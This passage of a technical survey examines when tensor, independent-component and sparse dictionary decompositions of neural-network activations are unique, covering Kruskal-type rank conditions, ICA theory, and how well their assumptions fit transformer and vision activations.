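3. Each decomposition now has g_C + 2 components. The remaining original atoms are still independent, because any m − g_D atoms of D were independent, and so are the remaining code rows. The eigenvalue argument therefore matches groups of components in the two decompositions, up to the directions that we projected out.
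4. Repeat this with different deletions to remove the leftover ambiguity. Some small group of original atoms or code rows must then span the same subspace as a group from the rival. Projecting out this subspace leaves a smaller problem that still meets Kruskal's condition, and induction does the rest.

Kruskal's condition is necessary for uniqueness when there are two or three components, but not in general. Domanov and De Lathauwer list a necessary condition that matters for activations: in every unique decomposition with at least two components, all three Kruskal ranks are at least 2. Two components with parallel profiles in any mode therefore rule out uniqueness.

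### Replacing Kruskal ranks with ordinary ranks

A single dependent set of atoms can lower the Kruskal rank of a whole dictionary. Lovitz and Petrov (2021), in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, use the ordinary ranks of subsets instead. For a set S of components, let D_S, Z_S and C_S contain only the atoms, code rows and profiles in S. The decomposition is essentially unique if

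rank D_S + rank Z_S + rank C_S ≥ 2|S| + 2

for every S with at least two components. Kruskal's condition implies this one. To see that the new condition covers more cases, replace the fourth atom in the example with the sum of the first two. The Kruskal rank of the dictionary falls to 2 and Kruskal's condition fails with three slices, since 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. But the ordinary ranks of the full set sum to 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, and every smaller set also passes. For example, the three dependent atoms need a total of 8 and have 2 + 3 + 3.

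The proof combines the original terms with the negated terms of the rival decomposition, giving a collection that sums to zero. By Lovitz and Petrov's splitting theorem, if the ranks of such a collection are large enough, it divides into two groups whose spans meet only at zero, so each group sums to zero by itself. Dividing the groups repeatedly leaves pairs that match each original term with an identical term from the rival decomposition.

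Sivan (2026), in *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization*, shows that Lovitz and Petrov's condition can be checked in polynomial time, whereas checking Kruskal's less general condition is NP-hard. Lovitz and Petrov had expected the two to be about equally hard to check, because both seem to involve every subset of components. But the sum of the ranks minus 2|S| is a submodular function, which means that adding a component to S increases it by no more than adding that component to a subset of S. Known algorithms minimize such functions in polynomial time. Minimizing this one once for each pair of components, over all the sets that contain the pair, shows whether any set fails the condition.

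Sivan also gives a randomized polynomial-time algorithm that finds the decomposition whenever the condition holds. This answers a question that had been open since Kruskal's paper and carried a $100 prize. Like the two-slice argument, the algorithm computes two matrices from the array and separates the components by their eigenvalues, but here each component has a two-dimensional eigenspace.

The result is a better certificate than most in earlier sections. If the fitted factors of an array pass the test, they rule out every other decomposition with m or fewer components, even one that would fail the test. If at most m components generated the array exactly, the fit has recovered them. As with matrices, the certificate for an inexact fit applies only to the reconstruction.

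### Tokens, dimensions and layers

For 768-dimensional activations at 12 layers, k_D is at most 768, k_C is at most 12 and k_Z is at most m. Kruskal's condition therefore requires 768 + m + 12 ≥ 2m + 2, or m ≤ 778. Lovitz and Petrov's condition has the same limit, because the full set of components must satisfy the same inequality. This limit is only ten components higher than that of the two-slice argument. Certifying the running example's 4,096 components with either condition would require at least 3,330 slices.

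A different test could cover many more components if the rows of Z are linearly independent, which requires at least m tokens. One token's activations at all layers form a 768 × 12 matrix, which is a weighted sum of m rank-one matrices, each made from an atom and its profile. When the rows of Z are independent, the token matrices span the same space as these m rank-one matrices. The data therefore determine that space, and any other decomposition must also use rank-one matrices from it. Domanov and De Lathauwer credit Jiang and Sidiropoulos with showing that the decomposition is unique exactly when no linear combination of two or more of the original rank-one matrices has rank one or zero.

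A matrix has rank at most one when all its 2 × 2 determinants are zero. For a combination of rank-one matrices with weights w₁, …, w_m, each determinant is a linear function of the products wᵢwⱼ with i < j, because the squares cancel. Setting the determinants to zero gives a system of linear equations in these products. If the system has linearly independent columns, every product must be zero, so only one weight can be nonzero and the decomposition is unique.

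The system has n(n − 1)L(L − 1)/4 equations and m(m − 1)/2 unknown products. Its columns can be independent only if

m(m − 1) ≤ n(n − 1)L(L − 1)/2.

For n = 768 and L = 12, the largest such m is 6,235. For m = 4096, nine slices satisfy the inequality.

| Condition | Most components with 12 layers | Slices needed for 4,096 components | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue argument | 768 | impossible | polynomial time |
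| Kruskal | 778 | 3,330 | NP-hard |
| Lovitz and Petrov | 778 | 3,330 | polynomial time |
| Determinant test | 6,235 | 9 | polynomial time |

The numbers in the last row come from counting equations, so they show only when the test could succeed. A particular dictionary may still fail it, and one pair of parallel profiles is enough to make it fail. A typical array may nevertheless determine more than 6,235 components. The 768 × 12 matrices of rank one form a 779-dimensional set in a 9,216-dimensional space. A typical subspace of up to 8,437 dimensions would contain none of them by chance, which suggests that typical decompositions stay unique up to about that many components.

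The test can also be impractical, even though it runs in polynomial time. For 4,096 components, the system has 19.4 million equations and 8.4 million unknowns, and storing the dot products between its columns in single precision would take about 280 terabytes. A researcher could test random atoms and profiles at smaller sizes, but that wouldn't certify a particular trained dictionary.

### What could supply the slices

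Uniqueness requires each component to keep one direction in all slices and change only in strength, by the same factor on every token. If the dog component doubles in strength between layers 3 and 4 on one token, it must double on every token.

Layers are the most obvious choice for the slices. In most transformers, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, so all layers share one coordinate system, and a direction written at one layer can persist at later ones. But persistence alone doesn't separate components, which also need to grow or fade at different rates. Suppose each component appears at one of the 12 layers and then keeps the same strength. Only 12 profiles are possible, so at least 65 of the 778 components must share one, and the decomposition can't be unique. Attention is a further problem because it moves information between tokens, so a concept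 may reach one token at layer 3 and another at layer 8, which no single profile can describe.

Training checkpoints of one model also share coordinates, but a concept's direction may drift during training. With rephrased or translated prompts, the model stays the same but the tokens don't correspond one to one, so a researcher could use one activation per prompt, such as the one at the last token. Separately trained models are the hardest case because a given dimension of one model has no particular relation to the same dimension of another. The models can't share a dictionary until someone aligns their activations.

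The two-slice calculation can show that the assumption fails. With exact data and as many components as dimensions, non-real eigenvalues of X₂X₁⁻¹ rule out a real CP decomposition. For example, if one layer rotated every two-dimensional activation by 90 degrees, X₂X₁⁻¹ would be a rotation with eigenvalues ±i and no real eigenvectors, so no real decomposition with two components would fit.

Tucker decompositions relax the assumption. They replace the diagonal matrix in each slice with a full one, so that

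X_l = D H_l Z,

where the matrices H_l are combinations of a few shared matrices. A component can now turn into a mixture of others from one slice to the next, and a single Tucker decomposition can describe the rotation. But for any invertible matrix B, the dictionary DB with B⁻¹H_l in place of H_l gives the same slices, so the ambiguity of a single matrix returns. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a survey, conclude that individual Tucker factors aren't directly interpretable. Requiring orthogonal factors restricts the ambiguity but doesn't generally remove it. Standard algorithms choose one solution by convention, so repeated runs may agree on the wrong directions, as with the singular value decomposition in the first section.

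A compromise is to join each token's activations at all 12 layers into one vector with 9,216 entries. A component can then have a different direction at each layer, and 4,096 atoms are no longer overcomplete. If these longer atoms are linearly independent, the eigenvalue argument applies once the slices come from something other than layers, such as two checkpoints. The directions must then stay fixed between checkpoints instead of between layers. But neighboring layers often have similar activations, so the longer atoms may be close to dependent. The 4,096 eigenvalue ratios would also be even closer together than 768 would be.

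### Sparse nonnegative arrays

If the factors are nonnegative, their zeros can make a decomposition unique when the ranks are too small. In *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering*, Wang and Yuan illustrate this with an array that has two dimensions, two tokens and two slices:

X₁ = [0 1; 1 0], X₂ = [1 0; 0 0].

Each of the array's three nonzero cells is one component. A nonnegative rank-one term fills a box, which consists of every combination of its nonzero dimensions, tokens and slices. Nonnegative terms can't cancel, so the boxes of any other nonnegative decomposition must also fit inside the three nonzero cells. Any two of these cells differ in two of their three positions, so a box containing both would also contain a cell where the array is zero. Each term therefore fills a single cell, and the decomposition is unique among nonnegative ones.

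Lovitz and Petrov's condition fails here because the ranks for each pair of components sum to 5 instead of the required 6. The array has infinitely many three-term decompositions if we allow negative numbers, so the condition has to fail. Each t > 0 gives one with atoms (1, t), (1, −t) and (0, 1), the same vectors for the tokens and the slices, and coefficients 1/(2t), −1/(2t) and −t².

This family also shows that a best approximate fit may not exist. If we drop the last term, the other two reproduce the array except for an error of t² in one cell. At t = 0.01 the error is 0.0001 and the two multipliers are 50 and −50. A smaller t always gives a better fit, so no fit with two components is the best, and an optimizer would produce ever larger components that nearly cancel. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026), in *Border Rank=Rank for Kruskal Tensors and a Kruskal's Theorem for Skew Decompositions*,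 prove that when an array satisfies Kruskal's condition, decompositions with fewer components can't come arbitrarily close to it.

To extend the example into a general test, Wang and Yuan add a term τ(S) to Lovitz and Petrov's inequality, which becomes

rank D_S + rank Z_S + rank C_S + τ(S) ≥ 2|S| + 2.

Two components in S are linked if their nonzero entries overlap in at least two of the three modes (dimensions, tokens and slices). If the links don't connect all of S, no rival decomposition can redistribute weight among the whole set, and τ(S) is infinite. Otherwise, τ(S) is the number of modes, from 0 to 3, in which a rival decomposition would have to use a vector outside the span of the original vectors to connect the set.

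For any one set, computing τ(S) takes some linear programs and at most eight checks of whether a graph is connected. But the test has to cover every set of components, and Wang and Yuan give no polynomial-time shortcut like Sivan's. Five components have 26 sets to check, whereas 25 components have more than 33 million. (For an ordinary matrix, the test reduces to the requirement that both factors be separable.)

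In their simulations, Wang and Yuan drew random nonnegative arrays with five components and compared how often each condition proved uniqueness. Their condition's largest gain over Lovitz and Petrov's was 60 percentage points, for arrays with 12 entries per vector and a 4 percent chance that each entry was nonzero, so the average vector had about 1.2 nonzero entries. The new condition also seems close to necessary for arrays of this kind. Wang and Yuan found a different exact decomposition, or a shorter one, for 5,507 of 5,621 arrays with six entries per vector that failed it.

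The gain would be much smaller for typical activations. If the atoms have few zeros and most components appear at every layer, all pairs of components overlap in dimensions and layers, and τ(S) is never infinite. The extra term can then only make up for missing rank in those two modes. For 768 dimensions and 12 layers, rank D_S + rank C_S + τ(S) is at most 780, so the limit stays at 778 components. Sparsity across tokens alone doesn't help, because the components must be separated in two modes. The test suits nonnegative activations with sparse atoms, such as those involving only a few hidden neurons each.

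### Decompositions of real activations

Few researchers have applied CP decompositions to the activations of language models. Tarasov and colleagues call interpretability one of the least developed uses of tensor methods. They discuss three substantive works: one analyzes a layer's weights, another adds products of latents to an SAE's decoder, and the third writes a whole transformer as one large tensor. None of them decomposes an array of activations into rank-one terms.

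*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) applies CP decomposition to the activations of eight language models. For each layer, it builds an array indexed by prompt, token position and activation dimension, decomposes it, and uses each prompt's coefficients to classify the prompt as ordinary or adversarial. Good classification isn't evidence that the components are unique, because a linear classifier would work as well with any invertible mixture of the coefficients. The decomposition also assumes that each component has the same profile over token positions in every prompt, which is a strong assumption because the same position holds unrelated words in different prompts.

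Tarasov and colleagues describe an experiment in which Krishnan and Schulz compressed key-value caches, the vectors that a transformer stores so that later tokens can attend to earlier ones. The caches came from two language models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-13B. Variation across layers and attention heads had nearly full rank, and most of the redundancy was across tokens and features. At equal storage, with caches compressed two to five times, Tucker decompositions had lower error than CP decompositions. Varied profiles would help make a CP decomposition unique, but the higher error suggests that components with fixed directions describe these vectors less well. Caches aren't residual-stream activations, so this is only indirect evidence about how well a CP model fits the layer array.

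*fmxcoders* (2026) applies a CP decomposition to the weights of a crosscoder, an SAE that reads and reconstructs several layers through one set of latents. Each rank-one term combines a direction in activation space with one weight per latent and one weight per layer. For the running example with 12 layers, this replaces 37.7 million encoder weights with 4,876 numbers per term. Kruskal's theorem could show that this factorization of the weights is unique, but not that the activations determine the weights.

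Other three-way arrays come from statistics of the activations instead of repeated recordings, and methods based on statistical independence decompose arrays of this kind.

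## Uniqueness from statistical independence

Independent component analysis (ICA) treats an activation as a random vector x = Dz, where D is called the mixing matrix and the coefficients in z, called sources, are statistically independent. The sources don't have to be sparse or nonnegative. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) states the central theorem, which Comon proved in 1994. If the columns of D are linearly independent (so there are no more sources than dimensions) and no source is constant, then D is essentially unique exactly when at most one source is Gaussian.

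### Why non-Gaussian sources can't be rotated

The first step is whitening, a linear change of coordinates that makes the covariance matrix of the activations the identity. If we also scale each source to variance one and take m = n, the new mixing matrix must be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Covariances can't narrow it down further, because rotated sources are still uncorrelated and have variance one.

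For Gaussian sources, no other statistic helps either, as the first section explained. Suppose instead that two independent sources each equal 1 or −1 with equal probability. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. These are uncorrelated, but v is zero whenever u is nonzero, so they are dependent, which rules out the rotation.

The Darmois–Skitovich theorem covers all other cases. Under this theorem, if two linear combinations of independent sources are independent of each other, every source that appears in both is Gaussian. Let the rival sources be Bz for some rotation or reflection B. Each non-Gaussian source can appear in only one rival source, so its column of B has a single nonzero entry. If at most one source is Gaussian, at most one column remains, and it must also have a single nonzero entry because the columns of B are perpendicular. B can therefore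 only reorder the sources and flip their signs.

### How much independence is necessary

A network's concepts are unlikely to be fully independent. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) prove in *Beyond independent component analysis* that a weaker condition, pairwise mean independence, can be enough for uniqueness when D is square and invertible. This condition means that knowing one source doesn't change the expected value of another. Sources whose magnitudes rise and fall together satisfy it if their signs are random.

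If the sources are only pairwise mean independent, non-Gaussianity is not enough to determine D. In the example above, u averages zero whatever the value of v, and vice versa, so u and v are pairwise mean independent and we can't rule out the 45-degree turn. Ribot and colleagues show that fourth-order statistics determine D exactly when the sources' fourth cumulants, defined below, are all different, whereas in the example both are −2. Pairwise mean independence can't be weakened much, because if the mean of even one source may depend on one other source, the cumulants of any single order above two generally don't determine D. Pairwise mean independence also implies zero correlation, so concepts that tend to appear together violate it.

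SAEs also assume independent latents, according to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026). Minimizing the squared error plus a penalty on the coefficients is equivalent to finding the most probable code under Gaussian noise and a prior over codes. Because the penalty is a sum with one term per latent, the prior is a product with one factor per latent, so the latents are independent under the prior. But ICA's guarantee doesn't carry over to SAEs, because the codes that best fit real activations can still be dependent.

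### Transformations that preserve both parts of a model

Squires and Ravikumar derive ICA's uniqueness from a more general theorem. Each of their models consists of a distribution over concepts and a mixing that turns concepts into activations, and a researcher specifies which distributions and mixings to allow. Suppose that two allowed models, with mixings g and g′, generate the same distribution of activations. If the mixings are continuous and one-to-one, and all allowed concept distributions give probability zero to the same sets, then a transformation τ turns the first model's concepts into the second's. It sends each c to the c′ for which g′(c′) = g(c).

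Applying the transformation τ to the first model's concept distribution must give a distribution that the assumptions allow, and applying some allowed mixing after τ must reproduce the first mixing. If only reorderings and rescalings meet both requirements, the model is essentially unique. The theorem also covers some noisy mixings, such as those that add Gaussian noise with a known covariance.

For ICA, each assumption removes more transformations:

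| Assumptions | Remaining transformations |
|---|---|
| One-to-one linear mixing | Invertible linear maps |
| Also independent sources with variance one | Rotations and reflections |
| Also at most one Gaussian source | Reorderings and sign changes |

Squires and Ravikumar list only reorderings in the last step, but changing a source's sign also preserves every assumption. The theorem doesn't cover ICA with an overcomplete dictionary, because different sources can then produce the same activation.

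*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu et al., 2026) extends the theorem to data from several conditions, where the same transformation must keep the sources independent in every condition. For example, suppose two independent Gaussian sources both have variance one in the first condition, and have variances one and four in the second. A 45-degree rotation keeps them independent in the first condition but gives them a covariance of −1.5 in the second, so even Gaussian sources can be identifiable. This is the two-slice argument from the previous section, with covariance matrices as the slices.

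### More sources than dimensions

When m is greater than n, whitening doesn't reduce the problem to a rotation. A common alternative is to decompose the array of fourth-order cumulants. For activations with mean zero, its entry for dimensions a, b, c and d is

E[xₐx_b x_c x_d] − E[xₐx_b]E[x_c x_d] − E[xₐx_c]E[x_b x_d] − E[xₐx_d]E[x_b x_c].

These entries are also the fourth derivatives of log E[exp(tᵀx)] at t = 0, if that function is finite near zero. Since the sources are independent, the expectation is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

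log E[exp(tᵀx)] = Σ log E[exp((tᵀdᵢ)zᵢ)].

Differentiating four times gives the array

Σ κᵢ dᵢ⊗dᵢ⊗dᵢ⊗dᵢ,

where each entry of dᵢ⊗dᵢ⊗dᵢ⊗dᵢ is a product of four entries of dᵢ. The number κᵢ is the source's own fourth cumulant, which equals E[zᵢ⁴] − 3 for a source with mean zero and variance one. It is zero for a Gaussian. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) therefore allows independent Gaussian noise in the model, since the noise adds nothing to the array. For the same reason, the array contains no trace of a Gaussian source's atom.

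The sum is a four-way version of the CP decomposition, with D as the factor in every mode. Kruskal's condition for four-way arrays requires the four Kruskal ranks to sum to at least 2m + 3. Each rank is at most 768, so their sum is at most 3,072, and the condition can hold for at most 1,534 atoms. This is about twice the limit of ordinary ICA but well short of 4,096. The array has about 350 billion entries, of which about 15 billion are distinct.

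Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Wang and Seigal cite a theorem that the decomposition is unique for almost every dictionary if no κᵢ is zero and m is below a limit, which is about 19 million for n = 768. So the fourth cumulants determine a typical dictionary of 4,096 atoms, although a trained dictionary could be an exception.

The full distribution contains more information than the fourth cumulants. Wang and Seigal report that if no source is Gaussian, D is essentially unique exactly when no two atoms are parallel. This condition is as easy to check as the coherence, and it puts no limit on m. Uniqueness then depends almost entirely on the assumption that the sources are independent, which cannot be checked from D.

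Wang and Seigal prove that if one source may be Gaussian, D is identifiable exactly when it also has the property that no linear combination of the matrices dᵢdᵢᵀ equals bbᵀ for a nonzero vector b that isn't parallel to an atom. In 768 dimensions, almost every dictionary with at most 294,528 atoms has this property, and almost no larger dictionary does.

The atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) fail because b = (1, 2) gives bbᵀ = −d₁d₁ᵀ + 2d₂d₂ᵀ + 2d₃d₃ᵀ. To see the ambiguity, let e₁ and e₂ be exponential variables and g₁ and g₂ standard Gaussians, all independent. The activation (e₁ + g₁ + g₂, e₂ + 2g₂) has two codes:

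| Third atom | First source | Second source | Third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | e₁ | e₂ − g₁ + g₂ | g₁ + g₂ |
| (1, 2) | e₁ + g₁ | e₂ | g₂ |

The sources in each row are independent and only the third is Gaussian, so ICA's assumptions can't tell us which atom is right.

### A unique dictionary with unknown codes

Wang and Seigal note that the sources can't be recovered if m is greater than n, even when D is unique. Many codes then give the same activation, and independence doesn't determine which one produced it, because it describes how sources vary across many activations.

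Sparsity can fill this gap if D satisfies the spark condition. But if every activation has exactly 40 active atoms, the atoms can't be active independently, because learning that one is active makes the others slightly less likely to be. If 4,096 sources were independent and equally likely to be active, with 40 active on average, the number active would have a standard deviation of about 6.

Recovering D can also take far too much data. Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, study ten non-Gaussian sources in two dimensions, with atoms spaced 18 degrees apart. Only the rotation angle of the whole dictionary is unknown, and it is identifiable up to multiples of 18 degrees. But estimating it to within 4.5 degrees, with a 75 percent chance of success at every angle, takes at least 60 million activations, because all cumulants below order 20, including the fourth,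 are the same at every angle. The required sample grows exponentially with the number of sources. The lower-order cumulants don't help estimate the angle because the atoms are evenly spaced, so less regular dictionaries may need far less data.

### What a training objective determines

A related question is whether training determines the activations themselves. A language model's last layer gives token y the score wᵧᵀx, where x is the activation and wᵧ is the token's output vector, and the scores determine the token probabilities. Suppose that two models with activations x and x′ predict the same probabilities in every context. For any tokens y and 0, the log of the ratio of their probabilities must then agree:

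(wᵧ − w₀)ᵀx = (w′ᵧ − w′₀)ᵀx′.

If the differences wᵧ − w₀ are linearly independent for some 768 tokens, they form the rows of an invertible matrix W. With W′ defined in the same way for the other model, Wx = W′x′, so x = W⁻¹W′x′. A single linear map therefore relates the two models' activations in every context. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved this in 2021. The map is invertible if the second model's output vectors are also varied enough.

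The directions are still undetermined. If x = Ax′ and x′ = D′z, then x = (AD′)z, so the codes are the same but the atoms are different. An invertible A preserves sparsity and spark, but it can make perpendicular atoms nearly parallel, which changes the coherence and the isometry constant. It also changes which reconstruction errors are large, so an SAE might learn different concepts from the two models. Even within one model, matching the output probabilities does not favor D′ over any other dictionary for the same activations.

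The result also requires the predictions to match exactly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose predictions are close in Kullback–Leibler divergence but whose representations are very different and related by a nonlinear map.

Additional information about the data, such as class labels, can narrow the set of possible decompositions. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) shows that if the classes involve sufficiently different combinations of concepts, each class-related concept is identifiable up to order and a transformation of its own values, even with nonlinear mixing. The theorem assumes that these concepts are independent within each class.

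### ICA on learned representations

In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers. They assume that a network's output is identifiable and that the layers after the one of interest nearly preserve distances. Under these assumptions, separate training runs give nearly the same representation at that layer, up to rotation, reflection and translation. They then use ICA to choose the directions. They acknowledge that the assumption about distances is hard to test.

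ICA can then remove most of the remaining freedom. If representations agree up to an invertible linear map and a small error, whitening and ICA make them agree up to the order and sign of their components and another small error. The sources don't have to be independent, because ICA only has to choose the same directions in every run. But its objective needs a sharply defined optimum, which Gaussian data wouldn't provide. Recovering the true factors requires much stronger assumptions. The factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the process that generates the data must nearly preserve distances, and reconstruction must be perfect.

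Nelson and colleagues tested agreement between runs by comparing pairs of models with the same architecture, objective and training data. They used the next-to-last layer of Pythia-160M and of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and the averaged patch representations of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of images. They matched the original coordinates one to one, allowing sign changes. They also used paired activations to fit the best rigid map (with one overall scale) and the best linear map between the two models. For ICA, they ran it on each model separately and matched the components. The table gives the average distance between aligned representations, divided by the largest distance between any two representations.

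| Models | Matched coordinates | Best rigid map | Best linear map | ICA | Share of rigid map's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 | 40% |

ICA improved agreement in every pair without using paired activations to choose the directions. The gain was smallest for the language model, where even the best linear map left an error of 0.131. Dividing by the largest distance makes the errors look small, since a few outliers can be much farther apart than typical activations.

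Nelson and colleagues also tested whether ICA finds known factors, such as an object's color or position in computer-generated images. They measured modularity, the degree to which each latent encodes only one factor. On average over four image datasets, ICA raised an ordinary autoencoder's modularity from 0.39 to 0.65, while the best specialized method scored 0.59. But on the one dataset of real photographs, ICA scored 0.44 and the best specialized method 0.51. The researchers also used the known factors to help select the training settings, an advantage they wouldn't have with a language model.

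The last experiment used a masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. Classifiers had to detect whether a gene had been disrupted, using images from plates not seen in training. For the gene MTOR, the area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.663 with the original representation, 0.690 after whitening, 0.679 after whitening and a random rotation, and 0.705 after whitening and ICA. ICA had the highest score for all six genes. Because the classifiers were decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time, this is evidence that ICA's directions are more useful than random ones, though it doesn't establish that they are the true biological factors.

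ICA algorithms can fail to converge on language model activations. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied the standard FastICA algorithm to a million activations from each layer of GPT-2 small, and it converged at only 2 of the 12 layers. Scaling every activation to unit length raised the number to 8 layers, and also accepting layers where about 95 percent of the components had converged raised it to 10. Outliers are one cause of these failures. Nearly Gaussian components could be another, because rotating them among themselves barely changes FastICA's objective.

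## Which assumptions hold for transformer and vision activations

The uniqueness theorems for ICA require independent sources, those for plain NMF require nonnegative activations, and those for sparse recovery require every activation to be a combination of a few atoms. The network's architecture determines whether some of these assumptions hold. Testing the others takes measurements, and researchers have made far more of these on language models than on vision models.

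### Nonnegative activations

A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so plain NMF applies to the block outputs of a ResNet and to the hidden neurons of the few language models that use ReLU, such as OPT. Most transformers use smoother functions that can go slightly negative. GELU, which GPT-2, Pythia and the standard vision transformer use, falls as low as −0.17, and SiLU falls as low as −0.28. Llama and Gemma multiply the output of such a function by a second number that can have either sign, so their hidden neurons have no lower bound. The residual stream in both language and vision transformers also takes both signs, because it adds up the outputs of linear maps.

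Simple ways to remove negative values from activations before applying NMF don't work well. Adding 0.17 to every GELU neuron makes its values nonnegative, but an inactive neuron then has a value near 0.17 instead of zero, and the uniqueness of NMF depends on zeros. Storing the positive and negative parts of each coordinate separately also removes negative values, but the sum of two split vectors may not equal the split version of their sum. For example, (1, 0) and (−1, 1) sum to (0, 1), whose split version is (0, 1, 0, 0). Their own split versions are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which sum to (1, 1, 1, 0). For signed layers, the remaining option is semi-NMF, which needs a further criterion such as minimum volume.

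### What sparse reconstruction leaves out

The sparse theorems allow only a small reconstruction error, and the errors of real SAEs are large. If the residual were plain noise, the sparse model could still be right about everything else. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether it is noise, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They recorded about 247,000 activations on text from the Pile, fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of them and tested on the rest. From the activation, they could predict 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the residual's squared length, and 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the residual vector itself, averaged over coordinates. The tokens that smaller SAEs reconstructed worst were also the ones that larger SAEs reconstructed worst.

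The result for length is the better evidence that the residual is not just noise. Suppose an activation is a sparse signal plus independent Gaussian noise, and the SAE recovers the signal perfectly. The residual is then the noise, and a regression on the activation can predict some of it because the activation includes the noise, especially in directions where the signal is weak. But the squared length of the noise would be uncorrelated with the activation. In practice, the residual's squared length is correlated with the activation, so the SAEs must miss more in some contexts than in others.

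Part of the residual consists of concepts that a larger dictionary would learn. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the unexplained share of variance is roughly 0.186 + 2.708·m^(−0.317), where m is the number of latents. This gives 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.22 for a million. The floor of 0.186 is an extrapolation, but a dense component in the activations could produce one. In a control experiment described in the survey, widening an SAE reduced its error much less on Gaussian data, where error scaled as width^(−0.04), than on activations from GPT-2 small, where it scaled as width^(−0.26). Some missing concepts may also be sparse. Under Dorrell's conditions, even an optimal dictionary can leave a concept in the residual if that concept varies widely enough while the dictionary's atoms are inactive.

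In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) trained TopK SAEs on 18 text and 12 image representations of captioned photographs. With 8,192 latents and k = 32, the residuals on the COCO dataset averaged 0.370 for images and 0.234 for text, and every image representation had a larger residual than every text representation. On the CC3M dataset, the averages were 0.395 and 0.335, and the two groups overlapped. Nelson and colleagues' errors were also larger on DINOv2 than on Pythia. However, Bangachev and colleagues used one vector for each photograph or caption, so their results don't directly describe single patches or tokens. A photograph also usually contains more than its caption mentions, so the image and text inputs differ in content as well as format.

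Bangachev and colleagues consider these residuals small enough to support the sparse model, but they are large compared with the weakest coefficients. On CC3M with k = 32, the 5th percentile of the nonzero coefficients was between 0.022 and 0.042, roughly a tenth of the residuals. The guarantees for recovering a code's support require every active coefficient to be several times larger than the error, so they don't cover the weakest atoms.

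A smaller residual wouldn't prove that the dictionary is right either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs with the correct sparsity on synthetic data containing 3,200 true directions. A BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch, explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered only three of the directions with a cosine above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the 3,200.

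### Concepts that occur alone

Separability requires every concept to appear by itself in at least one activation. In some language models, token identity meets this condition before the first layer. Pythia and Llama encode position inside their attention layers, so their residual streams start as token embeddings only. Each activation at that point is one of a fixed list of vectors, and a dictionary with one atom per token is unique at k = 1.

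Deeper in the network, attention adds information from other tokens. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, gave three large language models sentences such as "the actor will see the chef." and recorded the activation at the final period. Linear classifiers could identify the subject, verb and object from that activation with high accuracy, so it contains information about at least three concepts from the sentence.

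There seems to be no comparable test for image patches. Many vision transformers add a position vector to every patch, and attention then mixes the patches, so even a patch of clear sky may not be a pure case. If one component is always present, no other component can occur alone. A researcher could subtract the average activation at each position before looking for pure patches, but this removes only the part of the position signal that doesn't depend on the image.

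### Concepts that always occur together

In GPT-2, every activation that enters the first layer is a token vector plus a position vector. If we add any vector c to all the token vectors and subtract it from all the position vectors, every sum stays the same. GPT-2 also uses the token vectors to score possible next tokens, but the change shifts all the scores in a given context by the same amount, so the model's predictions stay the same too. The activations and the model's behavior therefore determine the differences between token vectors, but not the vectors themselves. The cosine similarity between two token vectors depends on c, so it has no unique value. The same change is possible in vision transformers that add learned position vectors to patch vectors.

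Almost any token can occur at almost any position, so the supports in this example vary widely. But both coefficients are always one, so the theorems don't apply. Constant coefficients violate the sufficient diversity condition in Nelson and colleagues' theorem and Hillar and Sommer's requirement of independent codes on each support. Zhang and McCoy's sentences have a similar structure, since each contains exactly one subject, one verb and one object.

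When two atoms are always active in the same proportion, the ambiguity is greater. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers activations that all lie along one direction v. Choose any direction u at right angles to v, and let

d₊ = cos θ·v + sin θ·u, d₋ = cos θ·v − sin θ·u.

If both atoms have the coefficient a/(2 cos θ), the u parts cancel and the reconstruction is exactly av. Two opposite atoms handle negative values of a. With θ = 80 degrees, each atom points mostly along u, a direction unrelated to the data. A second SAE could use a different u, and then no atom in one SAE would have an absolute cosine above 0.03 with any atom in the other. Deleting one of the two active atoms leaves an error 2.9 times as long as the activation.

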